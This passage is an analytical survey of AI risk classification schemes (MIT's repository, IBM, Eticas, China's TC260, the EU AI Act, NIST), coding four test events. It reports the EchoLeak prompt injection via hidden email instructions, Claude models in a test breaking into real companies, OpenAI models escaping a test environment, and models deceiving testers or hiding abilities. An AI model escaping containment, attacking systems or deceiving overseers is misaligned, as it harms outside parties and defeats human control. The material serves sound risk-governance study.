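The totals change as the researchers add documents. The first version (August 2024) had about 770 entries from 43 documents, and the third (April 2025) covered 65 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Version 4 (December 2025) has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues described this version in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, and all repository figures below come from it.

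### How the researchers built it

In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for classifications of AI risk. These searches, citation searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened the records using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records up the queue. They stopped when 50 records in a row were irrelevant and other conditions were met, so they did not look at 9,343 of the records.

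This shortcut nearly missed one of four papers that the team already knew to be important, which was still several thousand places down the queue. The reviewers switched to a different model, which ranked the paper among the first two records. Checking for known papers exposed this problem, but it could not show whether the shortcut would miss papers the team didn't know about.

Of the 91 documents the team read in full, 43 qualified. Experts and other contributors later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The team found only 21 of the 74 qualifying documents through the database search and 13 through citations. The other 40 were recommendations, so the repository's contents depend heavily on whom the team asked and who replied.

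The researchers then copied every category and subcategory of risk in its original wording. If two documents each have the heading "privacy" with three kinds of privacy loss under it, they add eight entries to the database. The 1,725 entries therefore include many that describe the same danger.

To sort the entries, the team used "best fit" synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing scheme, try it on some of their data, change it where items do not fit, and repeat until it works. For the domains, they started with the six areas in a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and tried it on 100 entries. The most common entries that did not fit concerned failures and weaknesses of AI systems, so the team added a seventh area. They tried the new version on another 100 entries and then on the remaining 577. They have since added a 24th subdomain, for risks from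 AI agents that interact with each other, though the AI Incident Database still lists 23.

The repository's causal taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of ways AI could become dangerous, such as on purpose, by mistake or independently. The coders could not agree on what "cause" covered, since it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that a tool, such as a gun, is not an actor, and the term was changed to "entity".

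This method is quicker than building a taxonomy from scratch, but the starting scheme influences the result, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Six of their seven domains still follow the areas of that scheme, which was designed for language models.

### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk. The researchers could answer them for 1,480 of the 1,725 entries:

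| Question | Answers and their shares |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: does it occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

"Deployed" here means in use by end users, not only by developers. In the most common combination, at 18% of entries, a person deliberately causes harm with a deployed system. In the next most common, at 14%, a deployed AI system causes harm unintentionally.

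Every entry has exactly one answer to each question, as the formal definition by Nickerson and colleagues requires, but only because the taxonomy allows "other" as an answer. Judging by the shares Slattery and colleagues give for each combination, only about half of the entries have a definite answer to all three questions. "Other" also combines two different situations. For entity, it covers both harms that people and AI cause together and descriptions too vague to show who caused the harm.

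The coders classified each risk by the wording of its source document. Suppose hiring software rejects women because its developers trained it on a company's past decisions. If one document says that "AI discriminates" and another says that "developers use biased data", the coders would put the first risk under AI and the second under human, even though the fault and the fix are the same.

The shares of risks attributed to humans and to AI show whom writers tend to blame, which is a poor guide to which remedy would work. The researchers overlook this when they suggest that regulators address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards.

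### Seven domains and their coverage

The researchers assigned 1,506 entries to a domain. The table also shows the share of documents that mention each domain at least once:

| Domain | What it includes | Entries | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, toxic content, worse performance for some groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
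| Misinformation | False answers, loss of a shared view of reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on AI, loss of human autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, worse employment, devalued human work, AI races, weak governance, environmental damage | 19% | 77% |
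| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with people's, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare, interacting agents | 26% | 78% |

The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. The least covered subdomain is AI welfare and rights, which concerns the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. Only two documents mention it, and five mention risks from interacting agents. Unequal performance across groups and the loss of a shared view of reality each appear in 16% of documents.

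Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as consequences, but not all of the subdomains are consequences. "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality" is an impact, "false or misleading information" is closer to an event, and "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are causes. If a company skips its safety tests to release a chatbot before a rival does, and the chatbot then gives dangerous medical advice, one assessor could file the incident under competitive dynamics and another under false information.

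The subdomain numbering can also cause confusion. In the *Patterns* paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud. The project's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the two. A company that records only "4.2" in its register will not know later which subdomain it meant.

### Which domains have a counterpart elsewhere?

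Here is how the seven domains compare with the three security properties, the loss types that banks use and a typical company register:

| Domain | Security properties | Bank loss types | Company register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | None | Compensation for mistreated customers or staff | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Privacy and security | Close match | Data theft and privacy breaches | Cybersecurity and compliance |
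| Misinformation | Disputed | Bad advice to customers | Wrong answers to customers |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Attacks on an organisation's systems | Fraud and data theft | Attacks on the company |
| Human-computer interaction | None | Costly mistakes by staff who trust AI too much | Loss of skills among staff |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | None | Almost none | Only effects on the company |
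| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Mainly outages and break-ins | Faulty models and system failures | Unreliable products |

The security properties fit best in two domains, "privacy and security" and "malicious actors and misuse". Together these domains contain 29% of the coded entries, but the actual match is smaller because "malicious actors and misuse" includes propaganda and weapons that harm people without breaching any organisation's systems.

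Privacy also matches confidentiality only partly, because the repository includes cases in which an AI system correctly infers something sensitive. If a shop's software works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, the shop may have invaded her privacy even if it kept all its data secret.

Banks and companies already have risk categories that cover parts of most of the repository's domains, but these usually cover only their own financial losses. The repository's categories also cover harm to everyone else.

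Two subdomains resemble entries in company risk registers but concern nearly the opposite problem, so matching them by name would be badly misleading. Companies list competition as a risk because a rival might develop AI faster, whereas the repository lists it because developers may release unsafe systems to keep up. Companies also warn investors about the burden of new or conflicting AI laws, while the repository's "governance failure" covers laws that are too weak or too late.

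A few subdomains have no real counterpart in the borrowed schemes, none of which treats harm to an AI system as a harm in itself or covers the gradual loss of a shared view of reality. Risks from interacting agents are also a neglected topic, but they have a partial counterpart, since US bank supervisors already ask banks to consider how connected models could fail together. The repository's subdomain also includes agents that learn to collude, which a bank checking for shared assumptions could miss.

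### Where the four events land

The researchers put each risk in its single most relevant subdomain. On that rule, the most likely codes for the four test events are:

| Event | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | Human | Intentional | After deployment | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Wrong answer | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | False or misleading information |
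| Intruding agent | Other | Unintentional | Before deployment | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| Diffuse job effect | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |

For the data leak, EchoLeak, these codes describe what an attacker could have done to Copilot's users. An assessor who focused on Microsoft's mistake in designing Copilot would keep "human" but change the intent to "unintentional" and the timing to "before deployment". The subdomain could also be "compromise of privacy", which is in the same domain.

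If Air Canada's chatbot used AI, its wrong answer fits well under false information, where 87% of the repository's entries present AI as the cause. An assessor might instead choose "lack of capability or robustness", or "overreliance and unsafe use" because Moffatt trusted the answer. All three categories are in different domains. If the chatbot only followed fixed rules, the person who wrote them made the mistake, and it may not be an AI risk at all.

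The intruding agent is the hardest case to code. "Other" seems right for entity, because people told the Claude models to attack and left the internet connection open, and the models then chose real targets. But an assessor who accepted Anthropic's July explanation might choose "human", and one who accepted its September explanation might choose "AI". Intent is also hard to code, because the models expected to break into something but nobody expected the target to be a real company. Timing depends on whether testing a model that is already on sale counts as deployment.

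The subdomain is debatable too. Its description fits because the models acted against the testers' wishes, but the testers had given them the goal they were pursuing, which conflicts with the subdomain's name. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" could also apply, because it covers skill in cyberattacks and harm from an AI system's own failure.

The effect on jobs clearly fits this subdomain, whose description mentions automating jobs. The cause is less obvious. Of the subdomain's entries, 46% present people as the cause, 33% present AI, and 20% don't clearly present either. The most common category for intent is "other", at 43%. An employer that replaces graduates with software expects to hire fewer of them, so "intentional" is reasonable for that employer. But no employer aims to reduce young people's employment across a whole economy, so another assessor could call the combined effect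 unintentional.

### Overlaps and the word "privacy"

Slattery and colleagues judged the classifications they collected against the criteria of Nickerson and colleagues. Many aimed for broad coverage and let a single risk fit several categories. Others were concise but left risks out. Few described how their designers would revise them.

The researchers give the example of "privacy", which refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data in one document and to freedom from government surveillance in another. A company could prevent such leaks by removing personal details before training, but that wouldn't stop a government from using AI to follow its critics.

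The repository puts the leak under privacy and security, and the surveillance under malicious actors and misuse. This separation is probably its most useful feature for people comparing documents, because they can look up what a word refers to instead of assuming it has one meaning.

The repository's domains are not mutually exclusive, as the researchers say. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious actors. Assigning each risk to the "most relevant" category prevents double counting but does not settle which category is right, as is also the case for European banks.

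One researcher coded each entry and discussed difficult cases with the team. The team has not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way, but recommends doing so. In an early trial, two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records, but they were deciding which documents to keep, which is probably easier than sorting risks.

### What the counts leave out

The shares measure how often writers mention risks and are weak evidence of how often anything goes wrong. For example, false information and interacting agents each make up about 3% of the entries, but 37% of documents mention false information and only 7% mention interacting agents. A few documents describe the risks from interacting agents in great detail, and one covers nothing else. If that document had used broader categories, interacting agents would make up a smaller share of the entries, though the danger would be the same.

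The researchers also count related documents separately. Weidinger is first author of three of the 74 documents, including the one whose taxonomy the researchers used as their starting point. Two cover 13 subdomains each and the third covers 15. If one team publishes a similar list three times, the risks on it look more widely recognised than they are.

The selection rules leave other gaps because they exclude documents about a single industry, country or category of risk, and documents not in English. A hospital using the repository would therefore not find lists written only for medical AI. Users in specialised fields will need to add their own sources, as Slattery and colleagues recommend.

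The repository also gives no likelihood or severity for any risk, and does not show how one risk affects another. A company could use the 24 subdomains to check for risks it has overlooked, but not to decide which to address first. How often a risk is mentioned doesn't settle its priority either, because a rarely mentioned risk might be unimportant or just new. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now has a survey of experts on which risks could cause the most severe harm, and a tracker of reported incidents, which are better starting points for setting priorities.

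The repository still works well as a checklist, because a company can find a risk it had not considered even in a subdomain that only two documents mention.

### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM's AI Risk Atlas (Bagehorn and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by where they originate. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) lists its four groups as input, inference (when a finished model processes a request), output and non-technical. The Atlas divides these further by qualities such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and robustness. More recent descriptions add a fifth group for AI agents.

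This arrangement suits the people who build and run a system. If a problem starts with the training data, the data team can look for it before anyone trains the model. If it appears only in the output, another team can add a filter.

A single failure can still involve several stages. Suppose a bank trains a model mostly on loans to men, and the model then rejects women who would have repaid. The data team would call this an input problem, while the team that reviews decisions would call it an output problem. EchoLeak also involves two stages, because the hidden instructions arrive when Copilot processes an email and the harm occurs when private data leaves. The wrong answer fits best under output, the intruding agent under agents and the job effect under non-technical risks.

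Slattery and colleagues found 16 of their 24 subdomains in the Atlas, twice the median. These included effects on employment, but not dangerous capabilities, interacting agents or AI whose goals conflict with human goals. The team may have coded an edition without the group for agents, which could partly explain the gaps.

### The Eticas taxonomy

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, bases its risk taxonomy on what an auditor can test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that most taxonomies name risks without showing how to measure them. Version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has 10 categories and 70 subcategories. Eticas split a subcategory if testing it would require two methods, and merged any two that auditors would always test together.

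They also separate a risk from its "mechanisms", the ways it shows up in practice. For example, one risk is that a system produces worse outcomes for protected groups. Its mechanisms include barriers for people with disabilities and poorer service for some groups. An auditor can choose a test for each mechanism and still report one risk. This avoids some of the confusion of a list that mixes causes with harms.

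Their main example is a model that reveals personal data. A tester puts people's email addresses in the text that the model can see, then tries to get it to reveal them. The example uses published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4:

| Examples of disclosure given to the model | Addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
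| Three | 84% | 5 |

The grade depends on the highest severity, so the model gets an E, the worst grade. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because two of the three tests had a severity of at least 3. The average disclosure rate of 45% would not show that the model refused every time when given no examples and usually failed when given three.

The limits depend on how the model got the data. Severity 5, the highest level, starts at a disclosure rate of 60% when a user supplied the data and 30% when the model memorised it in training. The limit is lower for memorised data because the people concerned may have no idea that the model has their data. Vulnerability catalogues lack agreed tests and limits of this kind for statistical flaws.

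However, grading by the highest severity means that extra tests can make a grade worse but never better. This model would have looked safe to an auditor who ran only the first test, while one who ran all three would have given it an E. Grades are therefore comparable only if everyone uses the same tests, and a company that wants a good grade has a reason to hire the first auditor.

Such a comparison is difficult because Eticas has published only 32 of the 70 subcategories and keeps most of the mechanisms, tests and severity limits private. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the published limits a first attempt. They have tried the full process on only two of five core areas, privacy and bias, and used benchmark data rather than auditing a system in use.

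Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise the MIT repository for repeating equivalent risks, mixing harms with causes and having too many entries for an auditor to use, though they accept that collecting everything leads to repetition. These are fair criticisms of the database, but the last does not apply to the repository's 24 subdomains, which are easier to take in than Eticas's own 70 subcategories.

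Three of the four test events fit the Eticas taxonomy. EchoLeak could go under privacy or security, the wrong answer under reliability, and the intruding agent under a category for AI agents that act and use tools. The job effect has no clear place, because the closest category, autonomy and agency, includes the loss of workers' skills but not the loss of jobs. Eticas leaves out copyright disputes because an audit of a system cannot measure them. The same reasoning would exclude the job effect, since no test of a model would show how many graduates other companies decided not to hire.

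## Government classifications of AI risk in China, the European Union and the United States

Governments can attach legal duties to their risk categories, which researchers and auditors cannot do, though many official lists are voluntary. China's main framework sorts AI risks by how they arise, while the European Union's AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. In the United States, NIST has listed twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens.

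### China's framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has three main categories:

- Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. For example, a model may invent facts, or an attacker may poison its training data.
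- Application risks arise when people use AI, by mistake or with bad intentions. They include risks from AI agents, robots and automated cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are AI's effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The document's English contents page calls the third category "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another.

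The categories overlap. TC260 lists a model's hallucinations as an inherent risk, but also as a reason a robot might injure someone, which is an application risk. If a care robot misjudges where a bed is and drops a patient, one assessor could file the accident under inherent risks and another under application risks. TC260 groups its technical countermeasures under the same three headings, so an engineer working on the robot should find useful advice under both inherent and application risks.

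Users of the framework also grade risks by the AI's setting, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used, and then choose measures to match. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grading principles date from the 2025 version. The three factors can suggest different grades for the same system. For example, an agent that runs the pumps for one town's water supply operates on a much smaller scale than a translation app with 50 million users, but it could do far more damage than the app would by mistranslating a menu.

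The most visible change in version 3.0 is the attention to agents, which have their own appendix. TC260 divides their risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, problems with the tools they call, and damaged or stolen memory. For example, a travel-booking agent that books the wrong city has a planning fault if it misunderstood the request, but a memory fault if someone altered its notes about the customer.

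The framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). China also has binding rules on particular technologies, including recommendation algorithms and generative AI, as China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains. TC260's draft standard on classifying AI applications might eventually give companies more specific guidance.

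A company can put an AI risk in the right category and still have no accepted way to measure it, because testing is less developed than the categories. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails.

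### The EU's tiers of use

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It separates four tiers, each with different duties:

- The Act prohibits some practices altogether, such as social scoring. Most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 it has also prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator.
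- High-risk uses include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The company that provides such a system has to manage its risks, document how it works and give the organisations that use it the information they need.
- Some systems carry a duty of openness. For example, people should be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious.
- The Act places few or no specific duties on other systems, such as spam filters.

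The tiers therefore classify AI systems by how they are used rather than how they might fail. The same language model could fall in the lowest tier when it recommends novels and in the high-risk tier when it ranks job applicants. The scope of the US guidance on model risk, by contrast, depends partly on the technology.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, but legislators did much of the grading in advance. A company whose software ranks applicants, for example, does not have to calculate a probability to find its tier. This is a considerable advantage for AI. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, OECD, 2026) points out that such estimates are often unreliable because there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and tests do not always predict how a system will behave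 in use. However, a fixed list can miss a dangerous use that nobody thought of.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 also delayed the high-risk duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. An employer can already find out that its hiring software is high-risk, but the resulting duties will not apply until December 2027.

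Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models in this group must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

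A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Developers that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

A bank's risk manager could easily misunderstand the claim that a language model has systemic risk, because the term has a different meaning in finance. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the economy and the EU's internal market.

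The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

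Finance defines systemic risk by the system that fails, while the AI Act's definition starts with the capabilities that cause the harm. If a powerful chatbot helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, that is a systemic risk under the AI Act, even if banks keep operating normally. If 2,000 banks use the same small program to detect fraud, and an error in it makes them all block legitimate payments for a week, that could be a systemic risk in finance. It would not be one under the AI Act, because the program is not a general-purpose model and has no high-impact capabilities.

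The two can coincide, for example if thousands of banks relied on the same advanced language model and it failed for all of them at once. But a bank that matched the categories by name would wrongly treat the chatbot as a threat to financial stability and might not look for the fraud program.

### NIST's twelve risks

NIST published its profile for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, in July 2024. It supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that the US Treasury later adapted for banks. The twelve risks are:

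- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities
- Confabulation, NIST's word for false statements that a model presents with confidence
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content
- Data privacy
- Environmental impacts
- Harmful bias and homogenisation
- Human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting AI too much or becoming attached to it
- Information integrity
- Information security
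- Intellectual property
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content
- Value chain and component integration, which covers parts bought from other companies

Some of the risks NIST lists are kinds of output, some are harms, and the last, value chain, is a source of other risks. If a shop buys a chatbot that reveals a customer's address because of a faulty component, the failure fits data privacy, information security and value chain. NIST suggests actions for these risks, and one action can help with several of them.

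NIST wrote the profile in response to an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, it would have to rewrite at least part of the entries on information integrity, bias and the environment. Galdon Clavell and colleagues still used the profile's list of risks in July 2026 to check whether the Eticas taxonomy was complete.

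### Loss of control and misinformation in the three schemes

Here is where the three schemes put two widely discussed risks and two of the test events:

| Risk or event | China's framework | EU AI Act and code | NIST's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Inherent and derivative | One of the code's four systemic risks | No category of its own |
| False statements made by mistake | Hallucination, an inherent risk | Depends on the use | Confabulation |
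| Deliberate deception with AI | Application | Harmful manipulation, if serious enough | Information integrity |
| Intruding agent | Inherent or application | Loss of control or cyber offence | Information security |
| Diffuse job effect | Derivative | No clear category | Mentioned, but not one of the twelve |

TC260 puts the early and final stages of loss of control in different categories. It lists models that take permissions nobody gave them, deceive their testers or refuse instructions as inherent risks, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. Most incidents that engineers can study today belong to the first category, and a company might not connect them with the second if different staff are responsible for each.

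The EU code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A developer with a model above the threshold has to assess this risk before anything goes wrong. The tiers for AI systems instead require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program would therefore deal with human oversight, while the developer of the language model inside it would assess the risk of loss of control.

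NIST's list has nothing equivalent. The category with the closest name, human-AI configuration, is mostly about how people behave towards AI. The omission probably reflects the list's age, since few companies in mid-2024 had agents that could work alone for hours. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found the same gap when they compared their taxonomy with other frameworks. Only those written specifically for agents covered them well.

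Misinformation is harder to match, because the word can refer to an honest mistake, a deliberate lie or the spread of either. NIST separates honest mistakes from the other two. It would classify the wrong answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave as confabulation, if the chatbot used generative AI, and would put a campaign that posted 10,000 fake stories about the airline under information integrity. TC260 would put the chatbot's mistake under inherent risks and the campaign under application risks.

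In the EU, only the AI Act's transparency tier would most likely apply to the chatbot's answer. The airline would have to make clear that Moffatt was dealing with a machine, but the Act would not require the answer about bereavement fares to be correct. If the chatbot only followed rules that the airline's staff had written, it would not be an AI system under the Act. The campaign might count as harmful manipulation under the code, but that category is meant for deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and 10,000 stories about an airline may not qualify.

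### Where the intruding agent and the job effect land

TC260's framework comes close to describing the intruding agent. Under inherent risks, it mentions models that exploited flaws or faulty settings in their test environment to improve their scores, escaped isolation and broke into real systems outside it. Under application risks, it describes agents that break the rules while pursuing a legitimate task and attack a system on their own initiative.

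Neither description fits the Claude incidents perfectly. The models were not trying to cheat on a test, and the idea of attacking something came from the testers' instructions. An assessor who blamed the models' recklessness, as Anthropic did in September, would probably choose the inherent risk. Someone at a company the models broke into might prefer the other, because it is about cyberattacks.

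The EU's tiers do little to classify this case, because security testing is not on the list of high-risk uses. The rules for models probably apply, at least to models on the EU market that meet the threshold. "Cyber offence" describes what happened to the victims, but in the code it refers to models that enable large, sophisticated attacks. "Loss of control" describes how the models behaved, although the testers could still have stopped the runs. Choosing the wrong category would matter little, because the developer's duties depend on the model's tier and are the same for all the named risks.

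The closest match in NIST's profile is information security, which includes AI that finds and exploits weaknesses automatically. But a company using the profile to prepare for an incident like this one, in which no one intended an attack, would mostly find advice about attackers.

China's framework has a category that covers the effect of AI on young people's jobs. Wen traces it to version 2.0, in which TC260 added derivative risks such as challenges to employment. However, no company has to act on this category, and a single company could do little about a trend across the whole labour market.

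The EU imposes duties on high-risk uses of AI in employment, but it has no category that fits well when AI replaces junior workers. The high-risk uses include software that filters applications, recommends promotions or helps decide whom to dismiss. If a law firm receives 200 applications for ten junior posts and its software unfairly rejects 30 people, that software is high-risk. If the firm instead gives the junior work to a language model and advertises no posts, the 200 people never apply and the firm has not used AI for hiring. The second case is much closer to what Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

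NIST mentions effects on labour markets in the introduction to its profile as an example of a risk beyond any single system or organisation, but none of the twelve entries is about employment. The omission is reasonable because the profile is guidance for individual organisations, and it leaves effects on employment to other parts of government.

### How much do official documents overlap?

AIR 2024, an early study published in June 2024, compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 policies from AI companies and found 314 distinct risks. It arranged them in four levels, the highest of which consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

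The amount of overlap in such a study depends on how broad the categories are. If one government's policy mentions "cloned voices" and another's mentions "fake videos", the two have nothing in common at the most detailed level but match completely under "deception". Policies will look very different when they are sorted into 314 narrow categories, but nearly all of them will match when there are only four broad ones.

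The study is now mainly of historical interest. It came out before the first version of TC260's framework, and one of the US policies it covered was the executive order that Trump later revoked.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* is newer and covers far more documents. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents using the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. The results are from a 23 March 2026 snapshot.

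A language model rates how thoroughly each document covers each risk, on a scale from 1 to 3. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description. A bill that only lists "privacy" among its concerns would therefore get a low score.

Security weaknesses and attacks are covered by the most documents, followed by governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the least covered risks are AI welfare, interacting agents, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentrated power, and environmental damage. Interacting agents and AI welfare are also the two risks that the fewest classifications in the repository mention, so lawmakers and researchers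 seem to neglect some of the same subjects.

The effect on jobs belongs to a different subdomain, on inequality and the quality of employment, which is not among the five with the least coverage. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller exercise with bleaker results, scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and the documents barely addressed economic and societal risks. One person did the scoring, and the scale puts voluntary frameworks at a disadvantage because they cannot reach 3 without an enforcement mechanism.

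Most of the documents in the larger map are American, and most of those are federal, so the map provides little evidence of whether the United States, the European Union and China agree. It also counts failed bills the same way as statutes, and many of the documents were never law. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 43% of the documents that the researchers class as binding law have been enacted, 46% are defunct and the rest are still proposals.

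The language model's ratings have limits too. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for an earlier pilot of more than 950 documents after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A systematic validation was still under way when they released the map. They also found that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document uses the language of governance. This bias could partly explain why governance failure was the most covered risk in the pilot and the second most covered in the later version.

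Even if the ratings were perfectly accurate, they would measure attention to a topic, not agreement about it. Two laws that each devote a page to privacy could both score 3, even if one gives people the right to have their data deleted and the other lets the police keep such data for longer.

### Making the schemes readable to one another

A company that sells hiring software in several countries has to describe the same product in different terms for each regulator. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues describe two tools meant to make this easier. In computing, an ontology is a set of concepts and the relations between them, written so that software can read it.

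The first tool, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), provides the structure. It separates the source of a risk, the risk itself, its consequences and its impact on people, which is close to the division into cause, event and impact. For hiring software, a company could record that unbalanced training data are a source of unfair rejections, that these rejections affect applicants, and that a monthly check by a recruiter reduces the risk.

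The second tool, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies standard terms for those places. A company that writes "recruitment" and one that writes "talent acquisition" can both choose the same concept from the vocabulary. A program could then find every system for choosing employees among thousands of records, or flag the ones that might be high-risk under the AI Act. It could not do this reliably with ordinary text or a spreadsheet in which every company uses its own words.

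Golpayegani and colleagues took the terms from the AI Act and from international standards, including ISO/IEC 23894. They had to revise their work as the Act went through seven versions before becoming law in 2024. When they wrote, the European standards that will detail the Act's requirements were past their deadline and still incomplete. The terms in those standards may not fully match the Act's. The researchers have since added both tools to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a larger collection that a community group maintains, which should make them easier to keep up to date.

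The tools cover AI systems but not the general-purpose models for which the code of practice names systemic risks. They also cannot determine whether two categories mean the same thing, so a person has to choose how to link them. For example, TC260's "behaviour that deviates from expectations" could be linked to the EU code's "loss of control" as "same as", "broader than" or "related to". A model that hides its abilities from a tester fits the first category, but it fits the second only if people can no longer direct it reliably. Once a person has chosen the link, software will apply it repeatedly without checking it.

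Two assessors who use the same vocabulary could still disagree about the facts, such as whether a program "ranks applicants" or "helps recruiters organise applications". The choice of description may determine whether the program is classified as high-risk, so the company will prefer the one that avoids that classification.

### Whose harm counts?

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue from a human-rights perspective that taxonomies present human choices as objective facts about AI models, when institutions with their own incentives decide which harms to name. They also argue that words such as "safeguards" and "mitigations" steer attention towards technical repairs and companies' interests, and away from the people who were harmed and what they are owed.

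One of Domino and Weedon's examples resembles the intruding agent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. News reports described a rogue agent. Domino and Weedon note that independent investigators described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in, but treated governance as outside their scope. If "loss of control" is the only category available, people can easily overlook the role of those who configured the test.

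The official schemes strongly support this objection, because the choice of categories in two of them followed national politics. TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain risk of AI, which is a concern of the Chinese state. The White House wanted references to misinformation removed from NIST's framework, although the change of government had not made false information less common.

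The best reply is that anyone who makes a list has to choose what goes on it, including human-rights advocates. They would have to decide whether a graduate has a right to a first job that no longer exists, and people would disagree about that too. Technical categories also protect people who never read them. In the Claude incidents, an engineer's check for an open internet connection would have protected the outside companies, whatever anyone thought about accountability.

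Risk categories can also include rights. The AI Act includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and it gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of decisions about them. This answers part of the objection, because it links a risk category to a right that affected people can use.

The Act regulates how employers use AI to select people, so an applicant whom a law firm's software rejected could ask why, but a graduate who never saw an advertisement has no decision to ask about.

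## Incident databases: whether coders classify the same event alike

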